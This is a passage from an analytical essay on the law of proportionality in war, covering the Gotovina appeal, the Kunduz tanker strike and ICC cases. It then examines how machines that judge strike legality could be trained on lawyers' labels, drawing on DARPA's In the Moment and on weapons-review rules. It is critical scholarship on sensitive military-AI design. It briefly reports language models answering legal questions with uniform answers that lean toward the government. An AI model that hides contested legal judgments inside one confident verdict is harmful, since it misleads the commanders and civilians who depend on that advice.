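| Harry Konings, Dutch artillery expert | 155 mm gun at 14.5 km | Up to 55 m from internal factors, plus 18 to 60 m for each external factor |
| Marko Rajčić, artillery chief in Gotovina's district | 130 mm gun at 26 km | 70 to 75 m in distance |
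| Andrew Leslie, UN officer with artillery experience | 130 mm guns and rocket launchers | 400 m for a first shot |
| Trial chamber | Every weapon in all four towns | 200 m |

Konings's figures made a single margin hard to defend. He mentioned muzzle velocity, wind speed, air temperature and air density as external factors. If all four were at their worst and pushed a shell the same way, it could miss by 55 + 4 × 60 = 295 meters. If all four were at their mildest, the total would be 127 meters, or less if some errors canceled others. These sums are for a gun 14.5 kilometers away, but the guns shelling Knin were 25 to 27 kilometers from the town. The army also used rocket launchers, which scatter more widely than guns.

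The witnesses also disagreed about the wording of Gotovina's August 2 order, which told his units to support the offensive by, among other things, "putting the towns" under artillery fire. Konings thought soldiers might read this as permission for random shelling. Rajčić, who had helped carry out the order, testified that it meant shelling targets already identified inside the towns. Geoffrey Corn, an expert witness on the practical application of the law of war, said it could be read in several ways. The trial judges rejected Rajčić's reading because so many shells had landed far from lawful targets, so their interpretation of the order also depended on the 200-meter test.

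### The military lawyers' objection

The verdict alarmed a group of specialists, many of them former judge advocates, who met at Emory University in Atlanta. Lawfare said the group had remarkable legal and operational experience and reported that it had issued a set of consensus views. Twelve experts from the United States, Canada and Britain then supported a friend-of-the-court brief to the appeal judges, according to Duck of Minerva's *More on Gotovina* (2012). The brief argued that military practice had never established a 200-meter limit and that no commander could guarantee that even a lawful plan would be carried out perfectly, according to SENSE, a news agency covering the tribunal.

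Duck of Minerva objected that the court had in effect treated a 4% error rate in a complex operation as a war crime. But the percentage can't show whether the shelling was lawful, because calling it an error rate assumes an answer to what the trial judges had to determine, which was where the gunners were aiming. Four percent of 900 projectiles is 36. If all 36 were strays, the gunners did nothing unlawful by missing, but if they aimed those 36 at houses, the accuracy of the other 864 is no defense.

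The experts agreed, and they are close to the kind of people whose agreement matters here. But they had met to discuss a judgment that troubled them, and their report doesn't indicate how many former judge advocates would have supported it. *Significant Problems with the Gotovina Expert Report* (Opinio Juris, 2012) argues that the experts also misstated what the trial chamber held. The appeal judges declined to accept the brief, but they were already interested in the same issue. A commentary reposted on a partisan blog by Vukic notes that their questions for the appeal hearing highlighted the 200-meter test.

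### Five judges, one error, two outcomes

On November 16, 2012, all five appeal judges found that the trial chamber had erred, because it had not linked the 200-meter margin to any evidence or explained where the number came from. They split three to two over the consequences of that error. The majority reversed every conviction and freed Gotovina and his co-defendant, the police commander Mladen Markač.

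The majority reasoned that without a reliable margin of error, it couldn't rule out that every shell had been aimed at a lawful target. Military trucks and tanks had also moved through Knin, and a shell aimed at a truck might land exactly where the gunner intended but far from any fixed target. The other evidence gave the convictions little support, because the artillery reports were sometimes incomplete or in code, and many witnesses to the shelling had little artillery training and had been taking cover at the time. The majority thought the finding of a criminal plan depended on the finding of unlawful shelling, so it rejected both.

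Judge Carmel Agius agreed that the 200-meter test was defective but thought the defect didn't undermine the witnesses' evidence. On all three witnesses' figures, the farther a shell landed from a target, the less likely it was to have been aimed at that target. He listed impacts near Knin's hospital, about 450 meters from the nearest artillery target, and near its cemetery, about 700 meters away, which is more than nine times the error that Gotovina's own artillery chief had given. Gotovina's lawyers calculated that doubling the margin to 400 meters would bring most of the suspicious impacts within it and leave only 13 outside, and the prosecution didn't rebut this.

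In a passage included in Voudouri's casebook entry, *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, Agius also found a contradiction in the majority's reasoning. The majority relied partly on a shell having hit a police car in Knin. Agius asked how gunners who could hit a moving car could miss buildings by hundreds of meters when they had the exact coordinates. The majority didn't answer this point, though it isn't decisive, because a single hit on a car could have been luck.

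His case is strongest outside Knin. The appeal judges accepted that there was no evidence of moving targets in Benkovac, Gračac or Obrovac. Yet shells had landed about 700 meters from the nearest artillery target in Benkovac and about 800 meters from the nearest one in Gračac. Moving trucks couldn't explain those impacts, so the majority could rely only on the lack of an established margin of error. It might still have been right to acquit, since a few very distant impacts don't prove a general's intent. But it dealt with the impact evidence in three paragraphs, while the trial chamber had spent about 200 pages on the attacks.

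The other dissenter, Fausto Pocar, was harsher. According to Irwin, who reported from The Hague for the Institute for War and Peace Reporting, Pocar complained that the majority misrepresented the trial judges' analysis and wrote that the whole judgment "contradicts any sense of justice".

Two of the five judges picked at random would have had only a 40% chance of agreeing on the outcome. All five accepted the rule of distinction, under which an army may shell a barracks in a town but not the town itself. They disagreed about what the craters proved and about what appeal judges should do after finding a mistake. Agius thought the majority had a duty to formulate its own margin of error or another standard and apply it to the impacts. The majority did neither, and in a footnote it declined to take a position on whether armies may lawfully use weapons with particular ranges of error.

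A gunner therefore can't learn from Gotovina's case how inaccurate a weapon he may fire into a town. The judges also didn't resolve whether each shell must be aimed at a military objective or only the attack as a whole, a question Voudouri puts to law students. Gotovina's lawyers had objected to the shell-by-shell method. A lawyer who judges each shell separately could condemn a bombardment that a colleague, judging the attack as a whole, would approve on the same evidence.

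### The proportionality finding that nobody reviewed

The trial chamber had also made a rare finding on proportionality. Croatian gunners had fired at places in Knin where Milan Martić, the Krajina Serbs' political leader, might have been. The trial judges accepted that he was a lawful target but found the risk to civilians excessive compared with the advantage of shelling those places.

The appeal majority gave this finding little weight. It objected that the trial judges hadn't concretely assessed the comparative military advantage or established what damage or casualties resulted, but said it did not need to decide whether the attack on Martić was disproportionate. The trial chamber had declined to rule on the proportionality of the overall attack on Knin. The case produced only one proportionality finding, in a trial judgment of over 1,300 pages, and the appeal neither upheld nor replaced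 it.

The majority is right that a judge who calls a harm excessive should be able to describe what the attacker stood to gain. Its argument from the absence of recorded casualties is weaker, because proportionality depends on the harm the attacker expected, and a risk can be unacceptable even if no casualties are recorded.

Judges at the same tribunal also disagreed about the Old Bridge in Mostar, which Bosnian Croat forces destroyed in 1993. In 2013, the trial judges found that the bridge had been a military objective but that the effect of its destruction on the civilians who relied on it was disproportionate. In 2017, an appeal majority reversed the conviction for destroying the bridge because it had been a military objective. Pocar dissented again. The majority and the trial judges agreed on the bridge's military value but disagreed about whether that value was enough to decide the case.

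### What counts as an attack

Distinction and proportionality both limit "attacks", so judges have to decide what counts as an attack. Judges at the International Criminal Court disagreed about this in the case of Bosco Ntaganda, a militia commander in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo whom the court convicted in 2019 of 18 war crimes and crimes against humanity. The trial judges did not count two incidents, involving a church at Sayo and the looting of a hospital at Mongbwalu, as the war crime of attacking protected buildings. They reasoned that the crime concerned the conduct of hostilities, and that the fighting for those places was already over.

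The prosecutor appealed, and the judges invited comments from outside experts, who disagreed. Some wanted to keep Additional Protocol I's definition of attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. Others argued that hospitals and churches need protection most once a hostile force controls them.

In March 2021, the appeal judges rejected the prosecutor's argument by four to one but did not agree on a definition of "attack". Some limited the word to combat, while others extended it at least to the immediate aftermath. More evidence about the church or the hospital would not have resolved this disagreement.

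The narrower reading changes which rule a lawyer applies, but looting a hospital is still unlawful under other rules. Suppose soldiers capture a village and burn a clinic the next morning. One lawyer may record an unlawful attack on a civilian object, while another records unlawful destruction of property under the attacker's control. Both find that the soldiers broke the law, but anyone who counted only violations of distinction would record a disagreement.

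### The fuel tankers at Kunduz

Six years before the American attack on the hospital in Kunduz, a German officer, Colonel Georg Klein, ordered an airstrike near the same city. Taliban fighters had hijacked two fuel tankers on the night of September 3, 2009, and the tankers had got stuck on a sandbank in the river. Klein feared that they would be used against his base. After an informant told the Germans that only insurgents were at the tankers, Klein had two American jets bomb them. But many villagers had come to collect fuel. Estimates of the dead run to more than a hundred, and investigators never established how many were civilians.

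Germany's federal prosecutor closed the criminal investigation in April 2010, concluding that Klein had believed he was attacking only insurgents and so lacked the intent that a war crime requires. The prosecutor also reasoned that if Klein had expected civilian deaths, even several dozen would not have been out of proportion to destroying the tankers and killing the Taliban there.

That is one of the few official statements that come close to naming an acceptable number, but it is weak authority. The prosecutor had already resolved the case on the question of intent, so the outcome did not depend on this passage, and no trial court tested it. A lawyer who thought twenty deaths were too many could still have agreed that Klein shouldn't stand trial.

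Relatives of the dead sued for compensation. Germany's highest civil court rejected their claim in 2016, holding that the ordinary law on state liability did not cover combat missions abroad and that Klein had not breached his duties in any case. The constitutional court let that result stand in 2020. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had investigated the deaths adequately. Four official bodies found in Germany's or Klein's favor, but on questions of criminal intent, state liability and the quality of an investigation, so their decisions do not amount to four findings that the strike was proportionate.

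Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, then defense minister, was less consistent. He called the strike militarily appropriate in November 2009, then called it inappropriate less than a month later, after seeing further reports.

### Why judges so seldom reach the balance

In *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* (2024), Geoffrey Corn, the defense's expert in the Gotovina case, explains part of the shortage of rulings by distinguishing crimes defined by a result from crimes defined by conduct. Willful killing requires a death, but launching a disproportionate attack does not. The Rome Statute punishes the decision to launch the attack, so a commander can be guilty even if the bomb fails to explode.

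A prosecutor has to prove what the commander knew, but the best evidence is in the attacker's own files, and outsiders mostly have photographs of the damage. Corn thinks the results of an attack can raise suspicion but rarely, if ever, prove guilt alone. He also raises the possibility that judges might draw an adverse conclusion when someone resists a request for evidence about the decision. Without such a rule, an army that withholds its files is safer from conviction than one that opens them, as NATO's vague reply to the prosecutor's office illustrates.

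The Rome Statute doesn't make the failure to take precautions a separate war crime, an omission that Corn regrets. Careless verification of targets is often the easiest fault to prove, as the investigations of the Kunduz hospital attack showed. But in a prosecution for a disproportionate attack, that carelessness counts only as evidence that the commander knew the harm would be excessive.

Even when a court can see the files, the reasonable commander standard allows more than one answer, so a judge who would have called off the strike can't convict for that reason alone. The four invented lawyers set limits of 1, 4, 10 and 40 deaths for an attack on a fuel depot. If all four limits are reasonable, a court that punishes only clearly excessive harm might convict a commander who expected fifty deaths and would acquit one who expected five or thirty. Its rulings would cover the extreme cases,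 which the lawyers already agree are excessive, but wouldn't resolve their disagreement about five deaths.

Prosecutors also have a strong reason to choose charges other than disproportionate attack. If they can show that a commander targeted civilians, as in the case against Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, they don't have to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.

### Courts as a source of authoritative answers

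There are still good reasons to prefer judges' answers to those of a panel or a survey. Lawyers for both sides test the evidence, the judges explain their reasoning, and an appeal can expose an unjustified figure, such as 200 meters. Unlike a professor's opinion, a final judgment also binds the parties, and it can settle what a disputed term means.

Courts rarely decide the points on which targeting lawyers differ. In July 2025, for instance, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. The court faulted the failure to make sure that the target was military. The ruling is significant for distinction and precautions, but hardly any lawyer would have defended firing at an airliner without checking, and the judges had no military advantage to weigh against the 298 deaths.

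A harder case may come from Russia's strikes on Ukraine's power grid in the winter of 2022 to 2023. In 2024, the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials and commanders over those strikes. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that many of the installations were civilian objects and that, for any that were military objectives, the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive. A trial on the charge of excessive harm would require judges to compare the military value of disabling a substation with the harm to people who lost heat and water. The court doesn't try defendants in their absence, so it can't make that comparison until one of the four is in custody.

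## Expert labels as training data

Courts have left most of the contested points open, so an engineer who wants to train a weapon on legal answers has to collect them from lawyers. Suppose a legal adviser reads the file on the two-storey house that Adams and Baker argued over. She writes that the strike would be lawful, provided that the informant has been reliable before, the crew check the yard again before launch, and the mechanic is taking a direct part in hostilities. Somebody then enters her opinion in a database as "lawful" or 1, without her conditions.

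The database contains her label, 1, but not her three conditions. If the informant turns out to have lied, she will change her mind, but the label will still be 1.

### What training does with a label

A machine that judges strikes reads a file and outputs a probability that the strike is lawful. During training, software calculates a penalty for the difference between that probability and the label, then slightly adjusts the machine's internal numbers to reduce the penalty. It repeats this over thousands of files. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the machine gave to the recorded answer. For a strike labeled "lawful", the penalty is 0.42 for an output of 0.66 and only 0.01 for an output of 0.99, so training pushes the machine toward certainty. The push is equally strong whether a third of the lawyers objected or none did, because the label is the same.

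Engineers can also record the votes themselves. If 66 of 100 lawyers approved the strike, the label becomes 0.66, and the penalty for an output p is

penalty = −0.66 × ln(p) − 0.34 × ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest, at 0.64, when the model gives "lawful" a probability of 0.66, so it does best by reproducing the split among the experts. An output of 0.99 gives a loss of 1.57. Machine-learning researchers call the 0.66 a soft label and the plain "lawful" a hard label.

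Most of their recent work on disagreement concerns irony, insults and sexism, where nobody expects a single right answer. Their methods are easier to apply to legal verdicts than their numerical results are.

| Method | What the machine learns from | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One answer per strike | The size of the dissent and the reasons for it |
| Full spread of votes | The share of lawyers who approved | Who dissented, and whether it is always the same people |
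| Each expert separately | Every lawyer's own answers | Little, but somebody must still choose whose predicted answer counts |
| Discarding contested cases | Strikes on which the lawyers agreed | The cases for which a commander most needs advice |

### The person who breaks the tie

Legal datasets usually end up with one answer per case. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), a more senior specialist settled every disagreement between the people who labeled the court decisions. That is careful by the field's standards, since many legal studies use only one labeler or publish no agreement figure. Armies would probably also find it natural to have a colonel decide whenever two captains disagree.

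*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on the senior person who settles disagreements. Two legally trained readers judged whether each of 1,015 passages from French court decisions applied a particular article of the Civil Code without naming it. They agreed on 66.6% of the passages (kappa 0.33). One said yes to half of the passages and the other to 67%. A third expert then decided the 339 disputed passages and said yes to only 25 of them.

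The final labels were therefore 44% yes, which is stricter than either of the two readers who had read everything. With the same readers, the share would have been 42% if the adjudicator had always said no and 75% if the adjudicator had always said yes. Two readers and an adjudicator produce the same labels as a majority vote of three, but the outcome of every contested case depends on how strict the adjudicator is.

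Floro and colleagues deliberately chose difficult passages, so their agreement rate doesn't predict how often readers would agree on ordinary ones. Their second finding is more likely to generalize. About two-thirds of their best system's false alarms fell on the disputed third of the passages, and the other models they tested had the same tendency. When a model's answer differs from the label on a passage the experts disputed, it isn't clear which is wrong.

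### Keeping the votes

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) directly compares majority labels, soft labels and separate modeling of each person who labeled the data. Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect judged whether each comment was sexist. The speakers disagreed on about 31% of the comments in the test set.

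The three ways of training scored almost the same against the majority label, with the two models' average scores ranging from 0.751 to 0.755, where 1 is perfect. Soft labels usually brought a model's output closer to the real split on contested comments, but moved it further from the speakers' labels on comments where all three agreed. This makes sense if a model trained on soft labels learns to hedge in general. Such hedging might improve a weapon's judgments about contested targets, such as a refinery, but not about clear cases, such as a working hospital.

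Soft labels might help a machine recognize contested cases and refer them to a human, but the results are discouraging. Given one contested comment and one unanimous one, the best model ranked the contested one as more disputed about 67% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and a crude method based on word counts scored 59% on the same comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga conclude that identifying contested content for human review remains an unsolved problem.

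Strike files might be easier to learn from in one respect, because lawyers' disputes about what the rules mean tend to depend on the type of target. A model could learn that money changers and shared apartment buildings divide lawyers. Disputes about how many deaths are excessive would be harder to learn, because nothing in the file shows where lawyers begin to disagree.

Even a perfect soft label makes no difference if the next piece of software approves every strike that scores above 0.5, because an output of 0.66 then has the same effect as an output of 1. For the label to matter, designers have to make the weapon do something different when the score is in the middle of the range, such as wait or ask a person.

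### Modeling each lawyer

Averaging can also produce a view that nobody holds. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) collected legal experts' judgments on whether AI systems complied with European Union rules. Three experts rated one credit-scoring case 1, 5 and 5. The average of 3.7 suggests mild approval, but two of the experts strongly approved and the third strongly disapproved.

Modeling each expert separately keeps all three scores and also seems to be a good way to predict the spread of answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 15 teams tried to predict how people would disagree about sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and logical inference. The teams could predict the spread, each person's answer, or both. The top three teams all predicted each person's answer first, then added up those predictions to get the spread.

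Examples of a person's earlier answers helped the winning team a lot, while age and other background details helped hardly at all. If lawyers are similar, an adviser's past opinions would predict the next one better than rank or branch of service. But everyone whose answers the teams had to predict had also appeared in the training data, so the contest can't show whether the method works for newcomers, who join a legal office whenever somebody changes post.

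*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) models groups of people who tend to answer alike. Applied to lawyers' judgments on strike files, this method might separate those who follow the US reading of the law from those who follow the ICRC's, even if nobody had labeled the two readings. It might just as easily separate cautious lawyers from bold ones, since it groups them only by how they agree with one another.

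A weapon that predicts the judgments of forty lawyers must still settle on one action. Jury learning lets the user pick a panel from the modeled lawyers and use the panel's predicted verdict. This at least makes the choice of panel visible, so a minister or a court could ask, for example, why it included nobody who follows the ICRC.

### Throwing out the hard cases

Discarding contested cases is less cautious than it looks. Every remaining label has the support of everyone who was asked, but the system will still be used to assess contested strikes. Unless its designers build in a way to decline, it will extrapolate from clear cases such as munitions depots and empty fields, and no lawyer will have checked the result.

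Filtering out the strikes that lawyers disagree about also works badly when there are few lawyers. Of the 100 strikes Adams and Baker judged, 20 were contested, and they disagreed about ten of those. The filter would remove those ten and leave the other ten in the training set with firm labels, even though a third lawyer would have disagreed with some of those labels.

### Slips and doctrines

Having more lawyers label each strike does reduce errors from carelessness. Suppose all competent lawyers would agree about a strike if they read the file properly, but each misreads one file in ten and labels it wrongly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority label from three lawyers is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority label from nine is wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

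That arithmetic fails when the lawyers disagree because they learned different law. Suppose that 90% of lawyers trained in doctrine A would approve a certain target and only 10% of those trained in doctrine B would. The target could be a refinery whose profits pay for a war. An engineer collects verdicts from a pool of lawyers and takes the majority:

| Pool | Approvals from A | Approvals from B | Total approval | Label |
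|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% A, 30% B | 0.7 × 90% = 63% | 0.3 × 10% = 3% | 66% | Lawful |
| 30% A, 70% B | 0.3 × 90% = 27% | 0.7 × 10% = 7% | 34% | Unlawful |

The refinery is the same in both rows, and no lawyer has changed their mind. Whoever chose the pool chose the law.

Hiring more lawyers makes this harder to see. Three lawyers drawn at random from the first pool would produce the label "lawful" about 73% of the time, and 101 lawyers would do so more than 99% of the time. But 101 lawyers from the second pool would produce "unlawful" just as reliably. Each engineer could truthfully report that a new panel from the same pool would almost certainly confirm the label.

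A soft label of 0.66 represents the disagreement better than a hard label, but it is still ambiguous. It could come from this mixed pool, in which two A lawyers agree 82% of the time and an A and a B lawyer only 18%, or from a single school whose members read the law alike but find the case close. More intelligence about the refinery might resolve the disagreement within a single school, but it would do little for the mixed pool. To tell the two situations apart, the engineer needs to record which doctrine each lawyer follows, which takes one extra column in the database.

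Researchers often restrict whose labels they accept, usually for good reasons. In an early pilot, Bazaid and Zubiaga accepted anyone who lived in the right country. Some gave answers that diverged markedly from the rest, so the researchers began to require the right nationality and country of birth as well. That requirement is sensible for a study of how Egyptians judge Egyptian comments, but it also determined whose disagreement would count before anyone had measured any.

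An army that uses only its own legal advisers makes a similar choice. It has a decent argument for this, because its advisers apply the treaties its government has accepted, as that government interprets them. But it is misleading to present the resulting labels as what experts in general think.

### Asking the lawyers again

VariErr NLI, a dataset used in the 2025 contest, suggests a practical way to separate labeling mistakes from differences in doctrine. According to Leonardelli and colleagues, four people labeled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each answer. The same four people then judged whether each answer and explanation, including their own, was valid.

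Military lawyers could review each other's explanations for their verdicts on strike files. An adviser who had overlooked a second family in the building would presumably withdraw her verdict after reading a colleague's explanation. An adviser who counts wounded fighters as part of the civilian harm would keep his, and a colleague who doesn't count them might accept his reading as valid without adopting it. The engineer can then delete the withdrawn verdicts as errors and treat the remaining differences as real disagreement.

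*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) makes a related distinction between persistent disagreements that suggest the labeling instructions need work and "reasonable pluralism", where sensible experts differ at a deep level. It refers the second kind to a larger group of experts, who decide under the same guidelines, so that the project has a label it can defend. In the refinery example, though, a larger group from the same pool would return the same answer with more confidence, so the project would need to consider who belongs in the group.

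### Machines that all answer "24 hours"

Lawyers are expensive, so an engineer short of labels may ask language models instead. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, tested how well models match people on the kind of standard that targeting law uses. They asked 26 models 25 questions about reasonable amounts, such as how long a traffic stop should take or how many weeks a building project may overrun, and repeated each question 20 times per model. They also put the questions to 500 members of the public, about half of whom gave the amount they thought reasonable and half the ideal amount. None of the questions concerned war, and the participants didn't take part as lawyers.

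The models' middle answers were often close to people's, but the spread of answers differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, and on most of those the models' answers varied less. For example, when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home, the models almost uniformly answered 24 hours, as if the law set a fixed rule. People gave a range of answers, as one would expect when the law requires only reasonable notice.

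One exception was how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation, where the median answer was 10 days among people and 90 among models. The models' answers also varied more than the people's. This ninefold gap is hard to reconcile with Patel and colleagues' statement that no typical model answer was wildly different from the human one. They also noticed that the models tended to favor the government, including by allowing longer traffic stops and waits before trial. They call this observation preliminary. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

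If the same pattern held for strikes, ten models might all give the same verdict on a case that would split ten advisers, and the engineer would classify the case as clear. Majority voting wouldn't help much if the models lean the same way.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models handle military decisions, uses models as judges in a more controlled way. Three experts in military law turned legal principles into checklists. Three language models then applied the checklists to each answer and decided by majority vote whether it complied with the law. Under the proportionality checklist, the models compare the expected advantage with the expected harm "based on established case precedents".

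The checklist should leave the model judges less room to apply their own leanings. But courts have hardly ever ruled on how much harm is excessive, so precedent can't have supplied most of the answers. On the hard points, either the three experts chose an answer when they wrote the checklist or the models choose one when they apply it. This choice matters because disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations that Li and colleagues found, more than any other kind.

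### DARPA's In the Moment programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded a programme called In the Moment, which assumes that no ground truth exists. In DARPA's announcement, *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), programme manager Matt Turek said that ordinary ways of testing AI require people to agree on the right outcome, and that for difficult decisions they don't. He also rejected "one-size-fits-all risk values", because a commander's intent changes from one situation to the next.

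The programme began with battlefield medicine, particularly triage (deciding whom to treat first), and doesn't deal with the law of targeting. DARPA (2025) was still describing its interest as "difficult decisions where experts often disagree", as opposed to tasks with a clear right answer.

Turek took the basic idea for In the Moment from medical imaging. Radiologists often draw the edge of a tumor or an organ in slightly different places. Researchers therefore compare a program's line with the set of human lines, and if it falls among them over many trials, they call the program comparable to a human. In the Moment was to compare a program's decisions with a set of human decisions in the same way.

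For targeting, that test would be very easy to pass. The four invented lawyers would accept 1, 4, 10 and 40 deaths for a fuel depot, so a machine that always accepted 40 would fall within the human range. Radiologists' lines differ by millimeters and mostly cluster around a real structure, whereas the experts in De Wijze and colleagues' experiment didn't converge.

The programme's teams did more than check whether a decision fell within the range. They also described a decision-maker by a few attributes, such as how strongly a medic favors members of his own unit, or how much he considers whether a patient caused the situation. In the system described in Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, a language model rates each option on each attribute, and simple arithmetic then picks the option closest to the decision-maker's profile. Engineers can change the profile without retraining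 the model. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), the technical paper behind the method, reports that the method worked less well on two public datasets as the number of attributes grew.

The main published results come from the programme's evaluation team, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues). The participants were 64 military medical personnel, most of them from a group of combat medics. Each participant first made triage decisions that revealed their own attributes. They then saw decisions by several decision-makers, including an AI matched to their profile and an unmatched baseline AI. When they had to delegate to one of those two AIs, they chose the matched one 85% of the time.

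That 85% equals the target for the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the target as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI. But the 85% comes from a forced choice between two machines, so it doesn't measure how often medics would rather make the decision themselves. Across all the decision-makers, the correlation between similarity and trust was about 0.22, so similarity accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust.

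British and American researchers ran further trials with medics in October 2025, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 announcement from Dstl, the UK's defense laboratory. The medics learned only afterward that they had been judging an AI. The announcement gives no results.

In the Moment shows that engineers can build a machine that switches between several expert styles. Whether a legal adviser should have this feature depends on what the switch controls. If a government could set "count wounded fighters" to yes or no, the contested choice would be visible and a named official would have made it, which is better than hiding it in a majority vote. A general setting for permissiveness would be much worse. The programme's results suggest that people prefer a machine that decides as they do, so a commander who shares Lawyer D's tolerance for civilian deaths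 would probably prefer a machine set to the same tolerance.

In the triage dataset from *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), the instructions for "low protocol focus" tell the model that it may prefer to break rules when following them would lead to a worse outcome. A good medic should sometimes break rules for that reason, but a legal adviser who did so would no longer be giving legal advice.

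### Has any military published its labels?

No military appears to have published a set of strikes with its lawyers' verdicts attached. Some may hold such a set in classified files, but outsiders can't check which lawyers judged the strikes or how often they disagreed.

The closest published material is mostly academic. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a test from Virginia Tech, has 519 multiple-choice questions based on US military documents about the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics. Several reviewers checked a subset of the questions, and the team removed those on which the reviewers disagreed.

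One of the remaining questions describes a target whose destruction would bring a "significant" advantage and probably cause 15 civilian casualties. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm isn't excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. Adams and Baker would both choose that answer but still disagree about whether 15 casualties was excessive, so a machine trained on such questions would learn to state the rule without learning to judge when harm is excessive.

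*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) counts a simulated strike on a purely civilian target as a breach of a clear legal line, but treats a strike on a target with both civilian and military uses as a grey area that needs further assessment. Leaving the contested cases without a verdict seems better than inventing one, but it gives an engineer no labels to train on for those cases.

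The militaries' projects measure other things. Johns and colleagues mention the US Army Futures Command's MilBench, which tests knowledge of Army subjects. In December, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts under ASIMOV, a programme to develop measures of how ethically difficult a use of autonomous weapons is and how ready a system is for it. A measure of difficulty could record how much experts disagree about a case, which would be more useful to an engineer than another list of correct answers.

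### The argument over consistency

The best argument for training a machine on expert labels, despite all this, is that human advice depends partly on chance. If two similar families live beside two similar rocket stores, one family may survive because a cautious lawyer was on duty. That difference is hard to defend as respect for legal pluralism. A machine would treat both families alike, wouldn't get tired, and wouldn't misread one file in ten.

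Language models are not automatically consistent. Bazaid and Zubiaga ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra three times on the same comments and got varying answers. Across the language models they tested, writing the instructions in English instead of Arabic usually improved the scores. Engineers can remove the variation between runs fairly easily, but variation caused by wording is harder to remove because two officers will never describe a strike in exactly the same words.

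Suppose they succeed, and an army considers 1,000 strikes on refineries like the one in the example. If a lawyer drawn at random from the 70% A pool decides each strike, the lawyers will approve about 660. A machine trained on that pool's majority label will approve all 1,000.

| | Lawyers drawn from the pool | Machine trained on the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| If doctrine A is right | 340 wrongly refused | No errors |
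| If doctrine B is right | 660 wrongly approved | 1,000 wrongly approved |

If each doctrine is equally likely to be right, the lawyers and the machine both make 500 errors on average. But all of the machine's errors are unlawful attacks, while 170 of the lawyers' 500 are refusals of lawful ones. The machine makes fewer errors on average if doctrine A is more likely to be right. The 70% majority would be evidence for A if the lawyers had reached their views independently. If they hold those views because of where they trained, the majority mostly reflects which schools the engineer recruited from.

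Human disagreement is also useful as a warning, because a commander who gets conflicting advice knows that the case is contested and can refer it upward. The lawyer who reported the Baghuz strikes caused problems for his superiors, but without him there might never have been a review. A machine that gives one answer every time provides no such warning, and an error in its training could affect hundreds of strikes before anybody noticed a pattern.

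However, armies already impose a single reading of the law on their lawyers. An American adviser is supposed to follow the Pentagon's manual on refineries even if she disagrees with it, and few people consider that sinister, so the objection can't be to uniformity itself. The difference is that critics can point to a passage in a manual and reject it, as the experts in Quebec did with the one on munitions workers, but they can't do this with the millions of numbers inside a trained model. For disputes over what the rules mean, an army could reasonably avoid much of this problem by writing down its reading first and choosing labels to match. It could then correct every model at once if its reading changed.

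Writing down the official reading doesn't work for proportionality judgments, because there isn't one. If the four invented lawyers voted on a series of fuel depot strikes, three would approve at four expected deaths and only one at eleven. A machine trained on their majority votes would therefore learn a limit somewhere between four and ten. The army would apply that limit to every fuel depot, and its commanders might not know what it was.

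## Testing and certifying a weapon against expert judgment

An examiner could probably find that hidden limit in an afternoon, before the army bought the machine. She would keep describing the same fuel depot, adding one expected death each time, until the machine's answer changed from yes to no. No international rule on new weapons requires this test, and neither does the US directive on autonomous weapons.

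### What the current rules require

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that is developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article doesn't specify a method or require the state to publish the result. This works well enough for an artillery shell, because reviewers ask whether gunners can aim it and whether it causes needless suffering, and the commander who later fires it judges whether that particular attack is proportionate. If a weapon assesses proportionality by itself, the reviewers would have to assess thousands of its future decisions.

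The United States never ratified the Protocol, but it has reviewed the legality of its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, distinguish this legal review from two other processes. The legal review determines whether anyone could lawfully use the weapon. Senior officials separately assess whether an autonomous weapon meets Pentagon policy, and testers establish what it can do. A weapon that troops could lawfully use in an empty desert might therefore pass the legal review even if every legal adviser would object to using it in a city.

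The Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. Testing has to give enough confidence that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. It must also show that the weapon will complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended and that, if it can't, it will stop or ask the operator.

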